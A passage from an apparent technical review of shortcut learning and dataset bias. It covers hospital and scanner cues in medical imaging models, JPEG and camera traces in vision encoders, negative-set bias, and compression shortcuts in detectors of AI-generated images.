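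Inclusion that depends on Y alone also gives a factor of 1, because it changes how common the label is without making A informative. The factor can be 1 even when inclusion depends on both. For example, if 10% of cases enter when A and Y are both 0, A = 1 doubles that chance and Y = 1 triples it, the four probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which give a factor of 1. Conditioning on a collider therefore doesn't always create a correlation. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026), a paper on correlations in quantum physics, says that it "typically" does, and stresses that not all selection bias is collider bias. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) also separates the two. It groups one kind of selection bias with confounding, because an unmeasured variable affects both who enters and the outcome, and puts collider bias in a separate category. To tell such biases apart, it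 compares an observational study with a randomised trial, which provides outside information that a single dataset lacks.

### Coughs, symptoms and COVID-19 tests

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained classifiers to detect infection from recordings of coughs, breathing or speech. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) found 93 papers reporting evidence that this could work, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. The score was usually the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random infected person above a random uninfected one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

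Coppock and colleagues collected recordings from 67,842 people in the UK with laboratory test results, 23,514 of whom had tested positive. Most people in the national testing programme that supplied volunteers had taken a test because they had symptoms, so enrolment depended on both symptoms and infection. The correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 among people enrolled this way, compared with 0.15 in a general population where 2% are infected.

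Some of that increase can occur without collider bias. About 35% of the volunteers were infected, and a correlation coefficient can rise with the share of infected people even if the symptom rates among infected and uninfected people stay the same. For their simulated general population, the researchers assumed symptoms in 65% of infected people and, in the middle scenario, 20% of uninfected people. Those rates give a correlation of 0.15 when 2% are infected and about 0.45 when 35% are. On these figures, only the rise from about 0.45 to 0.66 requires enrolment to have strengthened the association between symptoms and infection.

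The best classifier had an AUC of 0.846 on a random split of the data. Its AUC fell to 0.619 on a test set with equal numbers of infected and uninfected people for each combination of age, gender and symptoms. Matching the training data in the same way raised the AUC only to 0.635. Some of the remaining performance above chance may come from unrecorded variables, such as background noise or unreported symptoms.

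Matching removes the correlation between symptoms and infection that exists in the population, so 0.619 understates how well the classifier would do in public use. For a fairer estimate, the researchers built a test set with the assumed rates of 65% and 20%. Audio alone scored 0.733, below the 0.757 of a classifier that used age, gender and questionnaire answers about symptoms. Combining the two gave 0.787, a small improvement over the questionnaire classifier.

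### Hip fractures and hospital routines

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) applied matching to hip X-rays in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They collected 23,602 X-rays from 9,024 patients at a New York hospital system and trained a model on 17,587 of them, of which 572 showed a fracture. They also recorded five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

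These variables can be confounders or proxies for confounders. A fall, for example, can break a hip and also send the patient to the emergency department, where staff use a particular scanner. Without any image, the hospital variables known when the X-ray was taken predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model. Adding the image did not improve the prediction.

To find out what the image model was using, the researchers kept all 207 fractures in the test set and chose a similar number of X-rays without fractures in four ways:

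| Choice of X-rays without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The model did no better than chance when everything was matched. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem.

The design of the model made this outcome more likely. Badgeley and colleagues used a network pretrained on everyday photographs, reduced its description of each X-ray to ten numbers and trained a simple classifier on those. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers, so the classifier had plenty of information about the scanner and perhaps little about the bone. They ran the same kind of test on a model by Gale and colleagues, trained on X-rays from Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. That model had about twice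 as many training examples, a fracture rate of 12% instead of 3%, and sharp images cropped to the hip joint. The test was also easier, because there were fewer variables to match on and they were less strongly associated with fractures.

The New York data may also contain a selection effect. Patients with fractures were less likely than those without to have pain on record. Pain is a common reason for ordering a hip X-ray, so a patient with no fracture probably needed some other reason, such as pain, to enter the dataset. Doctors ordering an X-ray after a fall may also have written "fall" and left out the pain.

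### Adding a second hospital

Combining two datasets can create a misleading correlation that neither contains alone. When all the images come from one hospital, their source is constant and cannot help predict the diagnosis. If researchers add images from a second hospital with a smaller share of patients who have the disease, the source of an image does help predict the diagnosis.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *When More is Less*, using four public chest X-ray collections (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest). Edema, or fluid in the lungs, appears in 26% of CheXpert images but only 1.2% of PadChest images. If the two are pooled, CheXpert supplies about two-thirds of the images but 98% of the edema cases. The shortcut is easy to learn. Even when networks were trained only to detect disease, a simple classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from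 their features.

For each ordered pair of hospitals and each of nine labels, the researchers trained one model on the first hospital's images and another on both hospitals' images. They tested both models on patients from both hospitals and compared worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by hospital and diagnosis. The model trained on both hospitals' images did worse in 47 of 108 settings (43%), even though its training data covered both test hospitals. When the researchers cut the pooled set to the size of the single-hospital set, the share rose to 51%, so the extra images had been offsetting some of the harm from pooling.

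Lower disease prevalence, a simpler cause than a hospital shortcut, may explain part of the harm. Adding a second hospital where the disease is rarer lowers its prevalence in the whole training set, which makes the model more likely to predict "healthy" wherever the image came from. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was only 0.16, so the models were already missing most of the sick patients in some groups.

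The changes within groups are better evidence of a shortcut. Compton and colleagues split patients by whether a rule based only on the hospital would classify them correctly. In 37 of the 47 settings, accuracy rose for the patients the rule would get right and fell for those it would get wrong. A general tendency to predict "healthy" would not obviously explain this, because both sets contain sick and healthy patients.

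The researchers then removed healthy images from the hospital with less disease until the disease was equally common in both. Training on the balanced pool gave better results than training on the unbalanced pool in 45 of the 47 settings, but it also beat training on a single hospital's data in only 33 of those. Some of the gain may reflect the higher share of sick patients in the data. Balancing worsened results in 26 of the 61 settings where the second hospital's data had helped before balancing, probably because it discarded images. Balancing can also fail under some causal structures.

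### Controlled selection in pathology

Researchers can also create the correlation on purpose, which lets them set its strength. For *SpurBreast*, Won et al. (2025) selected breast MRI scans so that features such as ethnicity correlated with the presence of a tumour in training but not in the test set. In pathology, *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) warns that models may learn a hospital's staining or scanner instead of the disease if one hospital supplies mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones.

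Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested this with six large pretrained pathology models on four datasets of tissue slides, each from two hospitals. They varied the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides while keeping the number of slides fixed. They measured the correlation with Cramér's V, which is 0 when hospital and diagnosis are independent and 1 when each diagnosis comes from a single hospital. The coin table has a V of 0.8. The test slides always had a V of 0.

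Accuracy fell as V rose, across models and datasets. The researchers averaged each model's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on the two classes) over the range of V. Across the four datasets, these averages ranged from 65% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%. CONCH and KEEP, whose features revealed the least about the hospital, had the highest averages, although KEEP was close to guessing on one of the breast cancer datasets. A low average can reflect weak general ability or weak resistance to the shortcut.

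They also tried ComBat, a statistical method that estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the features and removes those differences. It lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations of pretrained model, dataset and method for combining image patches, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 percentage points. Such corrections work least well when V is 1, because every difference between the hospitals is then also a difference between the diagnoses, and removing the hospital differences can remove the diagnostic ones too. Reweighting cannot help in this case because two of the four cells are empty.

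## Capture bias and acquisition artifacts

The capture biases described in 2011, such as centred objects and mugs with their handles on the right, are visible habits of photography that differ between datasets even when the surroundings are removed. Torralba and Efros cropped the cars from images in five datasets and trained a classifier to identify each car's dataset. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The PASCAL cars, for example, appeared at unusual angles.

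An *acquisition artifact* is a trace that the recording device, image software or protocol leaves in the input. People rarely notice these traces, which include sensor noise and the effects of compression. Some, like a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray, are easy to see once pointed out, and others are invisible.

A recording habit becomes a shortcut only if it varies with the label. A network can separate cats from dogs by JPEG quality alone if the cat pictures have quality 75 and the dog pictures 95, but not if every picture has the same quality. Likewise, a right-hand handle does not help to tell mugs from jugs if the jugs' handles are also on the right. A uniform habit can still leave gaps in what the dataset covers, such as a lack of night-time photographs.

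### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

The standard medical example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained networks to detect pneumonia. They also trained a network to name the hospital an X-ray came from:

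| Hospital system | X-rays | Share with pneumonia | Hospital correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% | 99.98% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% | 99.95% |
| Indiana University | 3,807 | 1.0% | 95.6% |

The hospital where an X-ray was taken was easy to recognise and strongly correlated with a pneumonia diagnosis. Part of the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals may come from the labels, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays also marked them as positive when their reports mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

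A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia but only 20% of the images without it. Therefore, in about 73% of the pairs that the AUC compares, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank the pair correctly.

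The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 mainly shows that the hospital cue inflated the combined score, rather than that the network failed in Indiana. When tested on one hospital system at a time, the same network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, both lower than its 0.815 in Indiana.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the cue did damage. Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. Pneumonia affected 5% of every group overall, but the split between the hospitals varied:

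| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks trained on the four unbalanced groups all did better than the one trained on the balanced group at the familiar hospitals, and worse in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the scores for the familiar hospitals and Indiana move in opposite directions throughout.

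One clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the tokens would probably not have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues divided the network's map of each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, although each region's features also depend on the surrounding parts of the image.

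Data from a single hospital can also contain capture bias. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the differences only when they looked through the images by hand.

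Testing at a new hospital can expose a model's reliance on a token specific to one hospital, but it may miss cues that come from medical practice everywhere. The use of a portable scanner is one such cue, because hospitals use these scanners for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports a related case, in which a model asked to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays relied partly on "wiring", such as pacemaker wires and ECG leads. Both cues reflect a doctor's earlier suspicion that the patient was ill, although the wires are objects in the image rather than traces of the scanner. A model that relies on such cues could do well at every hospital and still be of little use for patients nobody has examined yet.

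### Traces that people cannot see

Ordinary photographs also carry traces of how they were processed. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers (its features) for use in other tasks. They processed images in different ways and trained a linear classifier to predict the processing from the features. For encoders trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, accuracy could exceed 80% for JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing. Random guessing would give 17% for compression and 33% for the other two.

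Predicting the camera is harder to test, because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues therefore hid the central 95% of each picture, leaving too little to recognise the subject. With features from every image-and-caption encoder, the classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and with some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. This is far from reliable, but it shows that the features retain some information about the camera.

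A trace can be present without affecting what a model does, so the researchers also measured *distraction*. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test image according to the training images with the most similar features. In one run, the test image had the same JPEG setting as training images of its own class and a different setting from all other training images. In the other run, it shared its setting with the wrong classes. An encoder insensitive to compression would score the same in both runs, so the gap between the scores measures distraction. To test the effect of cameras, they used 730 scenes they had photographed with both a smartphone and an older digital camera.

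*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) looked for the origin of this sensitivity in the training data. It used Cramér's V to measure the association between an image's JPEG settings and its class, and found 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Part of each value is due to chance, because even if settings and classes were unrelated, V in a finite sample would be roughly √(classes/images), or 0.028 for ImageNet-1k and 0.039 for the full ImageNet-21k. The association is still stronger in ImageNet-21k after allowing for this.

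Across four network designs, networks trained on ImageNet-21k also encoded more information about processing and cameras, and this information interfered more with their performance. This fits the explanation, but the two datasets also differ in size and classes, and the training recipes differed too. The researchers had to control the correlation themselves to isolate its effect.

### Strengthening the correlation

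One study defined 22 compression labels by combining 11 JPEG quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two ways of storing colour. It randomly assigned one label to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then recompressed each image using its class's label with probability *p* and a random label otherwise. Cramér's V, which measures the association between class and compression label, is then roughly equal to *p*, so increasing *p* raised it from 0 to 1 without changing what the pictures showed.

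About 45 classes share each compression label. Even at *p* = 1, the label only narrows 1,000 possible answers to about 45, and the network needs something else to choose among them. The shortcut was nevertheless attractive enough to alter what the network learned:

- **Metadata prediction.** At *p* = 0, a linear classifier could predict the compression label from the network's features only about as well as chance. Its accuracy rose with *p*. So did its accuracy for resizing, camera manufacturer and lens aperture, although the researchers had tied only compression to the class.
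- **Semantic accuracy.** On ordinary test images, the network's accuracy at recognising objects barely changed at low *p* and fell at high *p*. On test images that followed the same compression rule as the training set, it rose.
- **Distraction.** The gap between the helpful and misleading compression settings widened as *p* grew.

The same network's semantic accuracy rises when the cue is right and falls when it is missing, which is good evidence of a shortcut. Results were similar with resizing instead of compression, and with two vision transformers. Tying a fraction of the classes completely to a compression label had a stronger effect than tying a fraction of the images in every class.

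Stojnić and colleagues also compared *p* = 0 with training on the original ImageNet. Compression was easier to predict after training on the original, which they take as confirmation that its natural correlations matter. This comparison is less well controlled than the rest of the experiment, because random recompression removes the natural correlation but also exposes the network to every class at many settings, which can teach it to ignore compression, as augmentation does.

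The networks differ in their later layers. After two of the five blocks of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, compression was easy to predict regardless of the training data. In the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, compression then became harder to predict towards the output, as if the later layers were filtering it out. When the training data contained a strong correlation, compression kept getting easier to predict through to the output.

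For camera settings, the researchers turned to Re-LAION-2B, a collection of images and captions from the web. About 40 million of its images include a record of the camera settings. An algorithm sorted the captions into 6,238 topics, which served as the labels. Pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. They then drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each:

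| Subset | How they chose the images | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | For each combination of camera settings, only its 40 most common topics | 0.396 |
| Baseline | At random | 0.255 |
| Weaker | For each combination of settings, equal numbers from each topic | 0.166 |

A combination here means the manufacturer, aperture, exposure time and light sensitivity together. Networks trained on the subset with stronger correlations were worst at recognising objects, and the camera consistently affected their predictions more. Networks trained on the subset with weaker correlations recognised objects best, and the camera tended to affect their predictions least. There was no clear pattern in how well the features predicted camera settings. Restricting each combination to 40 topics also reduces variety, which could itself lower accuracy. But most topics had similar shares in all three subsets,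 so a wholesale change of subject matter is unlikely to explain the results.

### Removing device traces

Flipping and cropping, which Torralba and Efros suggested for visible capture bias, do little against these traces, because a mirrored photograph is just as noisy and sharp as before. *Augmentation* can still help if it changes the right property. During training, Stojnić and colleagues randomly applied three alterations while leaving the labels alone:

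1. *Colour jitter* changes properties such as brightness and saturation, which disturbs a camera's characteristic colours.
2. *Blur* smooths out fine detail, where compression and resizing leave much of their signal.
3. *Greyscale conversion* removes colour altogether.

Blur alone made the network much less sensitive to processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to cameras. All three together substantially reduced both.

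The second remedy works on an encoder that somebody has already trained. It leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a linear layer, *f*, that transforms its features. Training sets this layer against a classifier, *h*, that tries to recover the JPEG setting from the transformed features:

1. Recompress ImageNet images with known JPEG settings, so that every image has a compression label. Start with *f* making no change to the features.
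2. Hold *f* fixed and train *h* to predict the compression label.
3. Hold *h* fixed and train *f* to make the prediction fail, using a loss with three parts. One keeps each transformed feature close to the original, another pushes apart the features of images with the same compression label, and the last moves *h*'s output towards equal probabilities for all labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, so that *h* can look for any trace that *f* has left.

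The first part of the loss is meant to stop *f* from hiding the compression by destroying everything else. It made little difference when *f* was a single linear layer, but it was crucial when *f* was a more flexible network.

The two remedies performed about equally well on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, and better in combination. All figures are percentages, except for distraction, which is in percentage points:

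| Remedy | JPEG prediction | Manufacturer prediction | JPEG distraction | Camera distraction | Semantic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 23.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2 |
| Augmentation | 30.7 | 21.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3 |
| Adversarial layer | 31.2 | 19.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5 |

The adversarial layer was trained only on compression labels, yet it also reduced the network's sensitivity to cameras. Some traces remained even with both remedies, since the classifier still predicted JPEG settings more accurately than the 16.7% expected from guessing. A more complex classifier might recover more. Using both remedies also lowered semantic accuracy by 1.7 points, although the adversarial layer maintained or slightly improved it on large pretrained encoders such as CLIP.

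Whether removing device traces is worth the drawbacks depends on how conditions will change. With augmentation, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, a test set of artworks and other renditions, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on a set of sketches. Training on greyscale and colour-altered pictures could help with sketches for reasons unrelated to cameras, so these gains do not measure the benefit of removing device traces alone. The adversarial layer is a better test because it does not alter colours. It helped many of the more sensitive encoders on such test sets but sometimes hurt less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2.

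Augmentation is riskier with medical images. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) warn that random alterations can hide the small features that reveal a disease, and that adversarial training often needs labels for the unwanted cue and can be unstable. They instead train a teacher network on a small, carefully chosen dataset without the shortcut. A student network then learns from the full dataset while matching the teacher's predictions at several layers. This method requires less knowledge of the cue, but someone still has to assemble the clean dataset.

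### When one fix exposes another shortcut

Treating compression also reduced sensitivity to cameras. Stojnić and colleagues say this contradicts *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), which found that fixing one shortcut often made another worse. Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding a second object beside each car. The task is to distinguish "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" ones, such as trucks. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, as with an alley behind a sedan. The second object independently matches the type of car at the same rate, as with a cow beside a truck.

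They compared ordinary training (ERM) with group DRO, a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss and needs labels for the cues that define the groups. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the usual mix of pictures to pictures with a mismatched cue:

| Training | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
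| Group DRO, background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Correcting only for the background more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by a mismatched object, and correcting only for the object doubled the drop caused by a mismatched background. But in both cases, accuracy on the hardest pictures, where both cues are misleading, rose from about 28% to about 40%. The same was true of all four methods that Li and colleagues tried with labels for one cue.

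Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains both results with a simple linear model. Each cue casts a vote whose weight depends on how often it agrees with the label in training:

weight = log(agreement / (1 − agreement))

A cue that agrees 95% of the time has a weight of about 2.9. Suppose the car itself provides a cue that agrees 90% of the time, which has a weight of 2.2. If only the object is mismatched, the total is 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2, and the answer is right only because the background offsets the object. Removing the background cue lowers the total to 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, which makes the answer wrong. If both the background and the object are mismatched, removing the background cue raises the total from 2.2 − 2.9 − 2.9 = −3.6 to −0.7, though the answer is still wrong. Removing a shortcut can therefore hurt some groups, but in this model it never lowers worst-group accuracy.

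The object's weight is 2.9 both before and after the second cue is lost. The gap between groups may therefore grow only because the model has lost a cue that happened to correct the first one's errors. The phrase "amplifies others" suggests that the model relies more on the remaining shortcut, which a larger gap does not necessarily show.

Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs with two shortcuts, a background and a watermark. Training on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising the watermark as well raised it to 98.2%. In another test with eight artificial shortcuts, removing four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on groups where only the other four were misleading.

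Li and colleagues' experiment differs from the JPEG experiments mainly in how the cues are related. The background and the object are independent of each other within each class and occupy different parts of the picture, so a network can learn to ignore the alley in the background and still use the cow. Compression, resizing and camera hardware, by contrast, all affect fine detail, so a network can pick up several of them through the same features. In the experiment with 22 compression labels, strengthening the link between compression and class also made cameras easier to identify, which points directly to shared features. If the traces do share features, removing those features should weaken all of them.

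The cues also differ in strength. In UrbanCars, each shortcut has a Cramér's V of 0.9 with the label, compared with 0.047 for JPEG settings in ImageNet-1k. Removing a strong cue affects many more predictions than removing a weak one. The measurements differ too, since Stojnić and colleagues looked at how much various device traces interfered with an encoder, whereas Li and colleagues measured accuracy on pictures where a particular cue was wrong.

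Li and colleagues also studied natural photographs, where the evidence for a trade-off is weaker. They found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. They also tested *style transfer*, which repaints pictures to make texture less informative. In a separate comparison that retrained only the last layer, style transfer increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. Li and colleagues suggest that repainting leaves the watermark intact or makes it stand out more. But ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, so the six-point increase amounts to three pictures.

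Their own remedy trains a separate output layer for each type of augmentation and weights the layers according to the kind of change it detects in a test image. It reduced the three gaps on UrbanCars to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but it requires knowing all the types of shortcut in advance. The adversarial layer of Stojnić and colleagues needs less prior knowledge as long as the unknown traces resemble compression. They did not test whether it changes a network's use of backgrounds or watermarks, and there is no evident reason why removing JPEG traces would remove those cues too.

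## Negative-set bias

A classifier learns which features separate a class from the negative examples. Torralba and Efros use boats as an example, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of boats, 900 of them with water in view, and 1,000 photographs of other things, 100 of them with water. Nine in ten of the pictures with water then show a boat, so a model can do well by detecting water. If 1,000 pictures of empty rivers, lakes and seas are added as negative examples, only 900 of the 2,000 pictures with water show a boat, and the model needs a better cue, such as a hull.

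Extra negatives correct only one side of this shortcut. Among the pictures without water, 100 in 1,000 show a boat both before and after the negatives are added, so the model may still reject a boat on a trailer. Only adding more positives that show boats on land would change that.

### The 2011 experiment

Torralba and Efros tested whether each dataset's negatives were a fair sample of everything that is not a car or a person. Since no such sample exists, they pooled the negatives from all six of their datasets as a stand-in. They trained a detector on each dataset as in their main check, then tested it twice on positives from the same dataset, once against that dataset's own negatives and once against an equal number from the pool. Keeping the number fixed kept the score for random guessing the same. The scores are average precision:

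| Dataset | Cars, own negatives | Cars, pooled negatives | People, own negatives | People, pooled negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 |
| LabelMe | 62.4 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 58.0 |
| PASCAL | 56.3 | 47.1 | 53.8 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet | 60.5 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MSRC | 74.5 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 71.5 |

On SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, the scores fell by roughly a fifth, which suggests that the detectors mistook some unfamiliar things for cars and people. Torralba and Efros thought Caltech-101 and MSRC were too easy to show an effect, although scores on MSRC fell by 6% to 7%. They credited ImageNet's result to the variety of its negatives. That could explain why its scores did not fall, but for them to rise, the pooled negatives must also have been easier for the detector than ImageNet's own.

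The test therefore measures how hard the pool is as well as how biased the dataset is. A detector trained on excellent negatives would still score lower against a harder pool, and detecting an unlabelled car in another dataset's images would count as a false alarm. The pooled images also carry traces of their source datasets, which let a classifier identify the right dataset out of twelve 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Each detector was trained on a single dataset, so it could not have learned to use traces of other datasets to rule out a car, but those traces could still raise or lower its scores by accident.

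The experiment tests only whether the negatives are representative. Torralba and Efros did not try to measure whether there are enough of them to distinguish a boat from the water under it, because that would take huge amounts of labelled negative data.

### COVID-19 X-rays with borrowed controls

In the 2011 datasets, positives and negatives at least came from the same collection. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and negatives from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset, with 408 positives from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negatives from the US National Institutes of Health. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore also distinguished the positives from the negatives.

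*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports that, in the extended version of the study, the network had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from its own dataset and 0.76 on a second dataset, so it lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The second dataset's negatives came from one hospital and its positives from several, at a different time, though it had looked safer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the second dataset scored 0.995 on that dataset and 0.70 on the first.

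The researchers tested whether the gap arose because the positives in the first dataset were more obvious cases, since people tend to publish striking X-rays. They relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. They also swapped the left/right markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient, which raised the network's estimated probability that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect.

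When DeGrave and his colleagues cropped every image to its central 75% to remove the markers and then retrained the network, performance on the other dataset did not improve, probably because the network could still use many other differences. Training a network to ignore the source does not help either, because source and diagnosis coincide exactly, as they did for the pathology slides with a Cramér's V of 1.

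Changing the negatives did help. A third dataset took its positives from the same Spanish collection as the second, but its negatives came from the same hospitals and period as its positives. It had about a twentieth as many images, yet a network trained on it scored 0.80 on the first dataset, compared with 0.70 for the network trained on the second. This is good evidence that the borrowed negatives had done harm, but 0.80 is not a reliable measure of skill at recognising COVID-19, because the test positives and negatives still came from different sources. Men were also overrepresented among the positives in both of the first two datasets, and networks could identify a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly, so sex was a possible shortcut that training on one dataset and testing on the other would miss.

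*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut. These classifiers detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positives and negatives in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other kinds of shortcut.

### Real photographs and generated images

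For a detector of AI-generated images, the negatives are real photographs. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined six datasets used to train such detectors. In all six, the generated images were lossless PNG files, while all or most of the real ones had gone through JPEG compression, which discards some detail.

Grommelt and colleagues studied GenImage, the largest of these datasets, in detail. Detectors trained on it tended to classify generated images as real after JPEG compression. This could be a shortcut, but compression might also destroy the traces that a generator leaves. To separate the two explanations, they compressed real portraits that had never been through JPEG. A detector trained with Midjourney images classified 80.5% of the uncompressed portraits as real, 94.8% after light compression (quality 95) and 100% after heavier compression (quality 60).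 Real photographs have no generator traces to destroy, so the detector must have been using compression itself as a sign of a real image.

Image size was a second shortcut, because each generator in GenImage produces images of one fixed size. The detector trained on 128-pixel images from BigGAN did well on most real photographs but poorly on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

To remove both shortcuts, the researchers used only real photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and dimensions close to those of the generated images. They compressed the generated images to the same quality and took equal numbers of real and generated images from each ImageNet class. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Average accuracy across GenImage's eight generators nevertheless rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a Swin-T, a small vision transformer.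 The comparison probably overstates the old detectors' accuracy, because their test images still contained the compression cue. Accuracy fell by about 7 points for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images and tested on images from Wukong, a generator with the same output size, so part of the earlier score on Wukong probably came from image size.

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, isolated the effect of compression by training three detectors on the same real and generated images. They compressed both classes at random for the first detector, only the real images for the second and only the generated ones for the third. For each test image they then measured the *score shift*, which is how much compression changes the predicted probability that the image is generated. Their measure of bias is

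bias = average over compression levels of |mean shift for real images + mean shift for generated images|

The score runs from 0 to 2. If compression only makes the two classes harder to tell apart, real images shift towards "generated" and generated ones towards "real", so the two shifts roughly cancel. If compression pushes all images towards one class, the shifts add up. The first detector scored 0.053, the second 1.059 and the third 0.876. Compression pushed the second detector's predictions towards "real" and the third's towards "generated". The usual robustness test, which compresses every test image equally and records the accuracy, gave similar results for these two detectors even though their biases were opposite.

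The problem persists in datasets of real and AI-generated images. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a collection in which all the real images use one JPEG quantisation table (the settings that determine how much detail to discard) and all the generated ones use another, so a program could separate them by reading only the file header. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested detectors that need no training on labelled images and so could not have learned the shortcut from a dataset. GenImage still distorted their results. One detector's score appeared to rise by 0.022 under compression, but by only 0.011 when the researchers first saved all the images at the same quality.

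### Wrong captions that give themselves away

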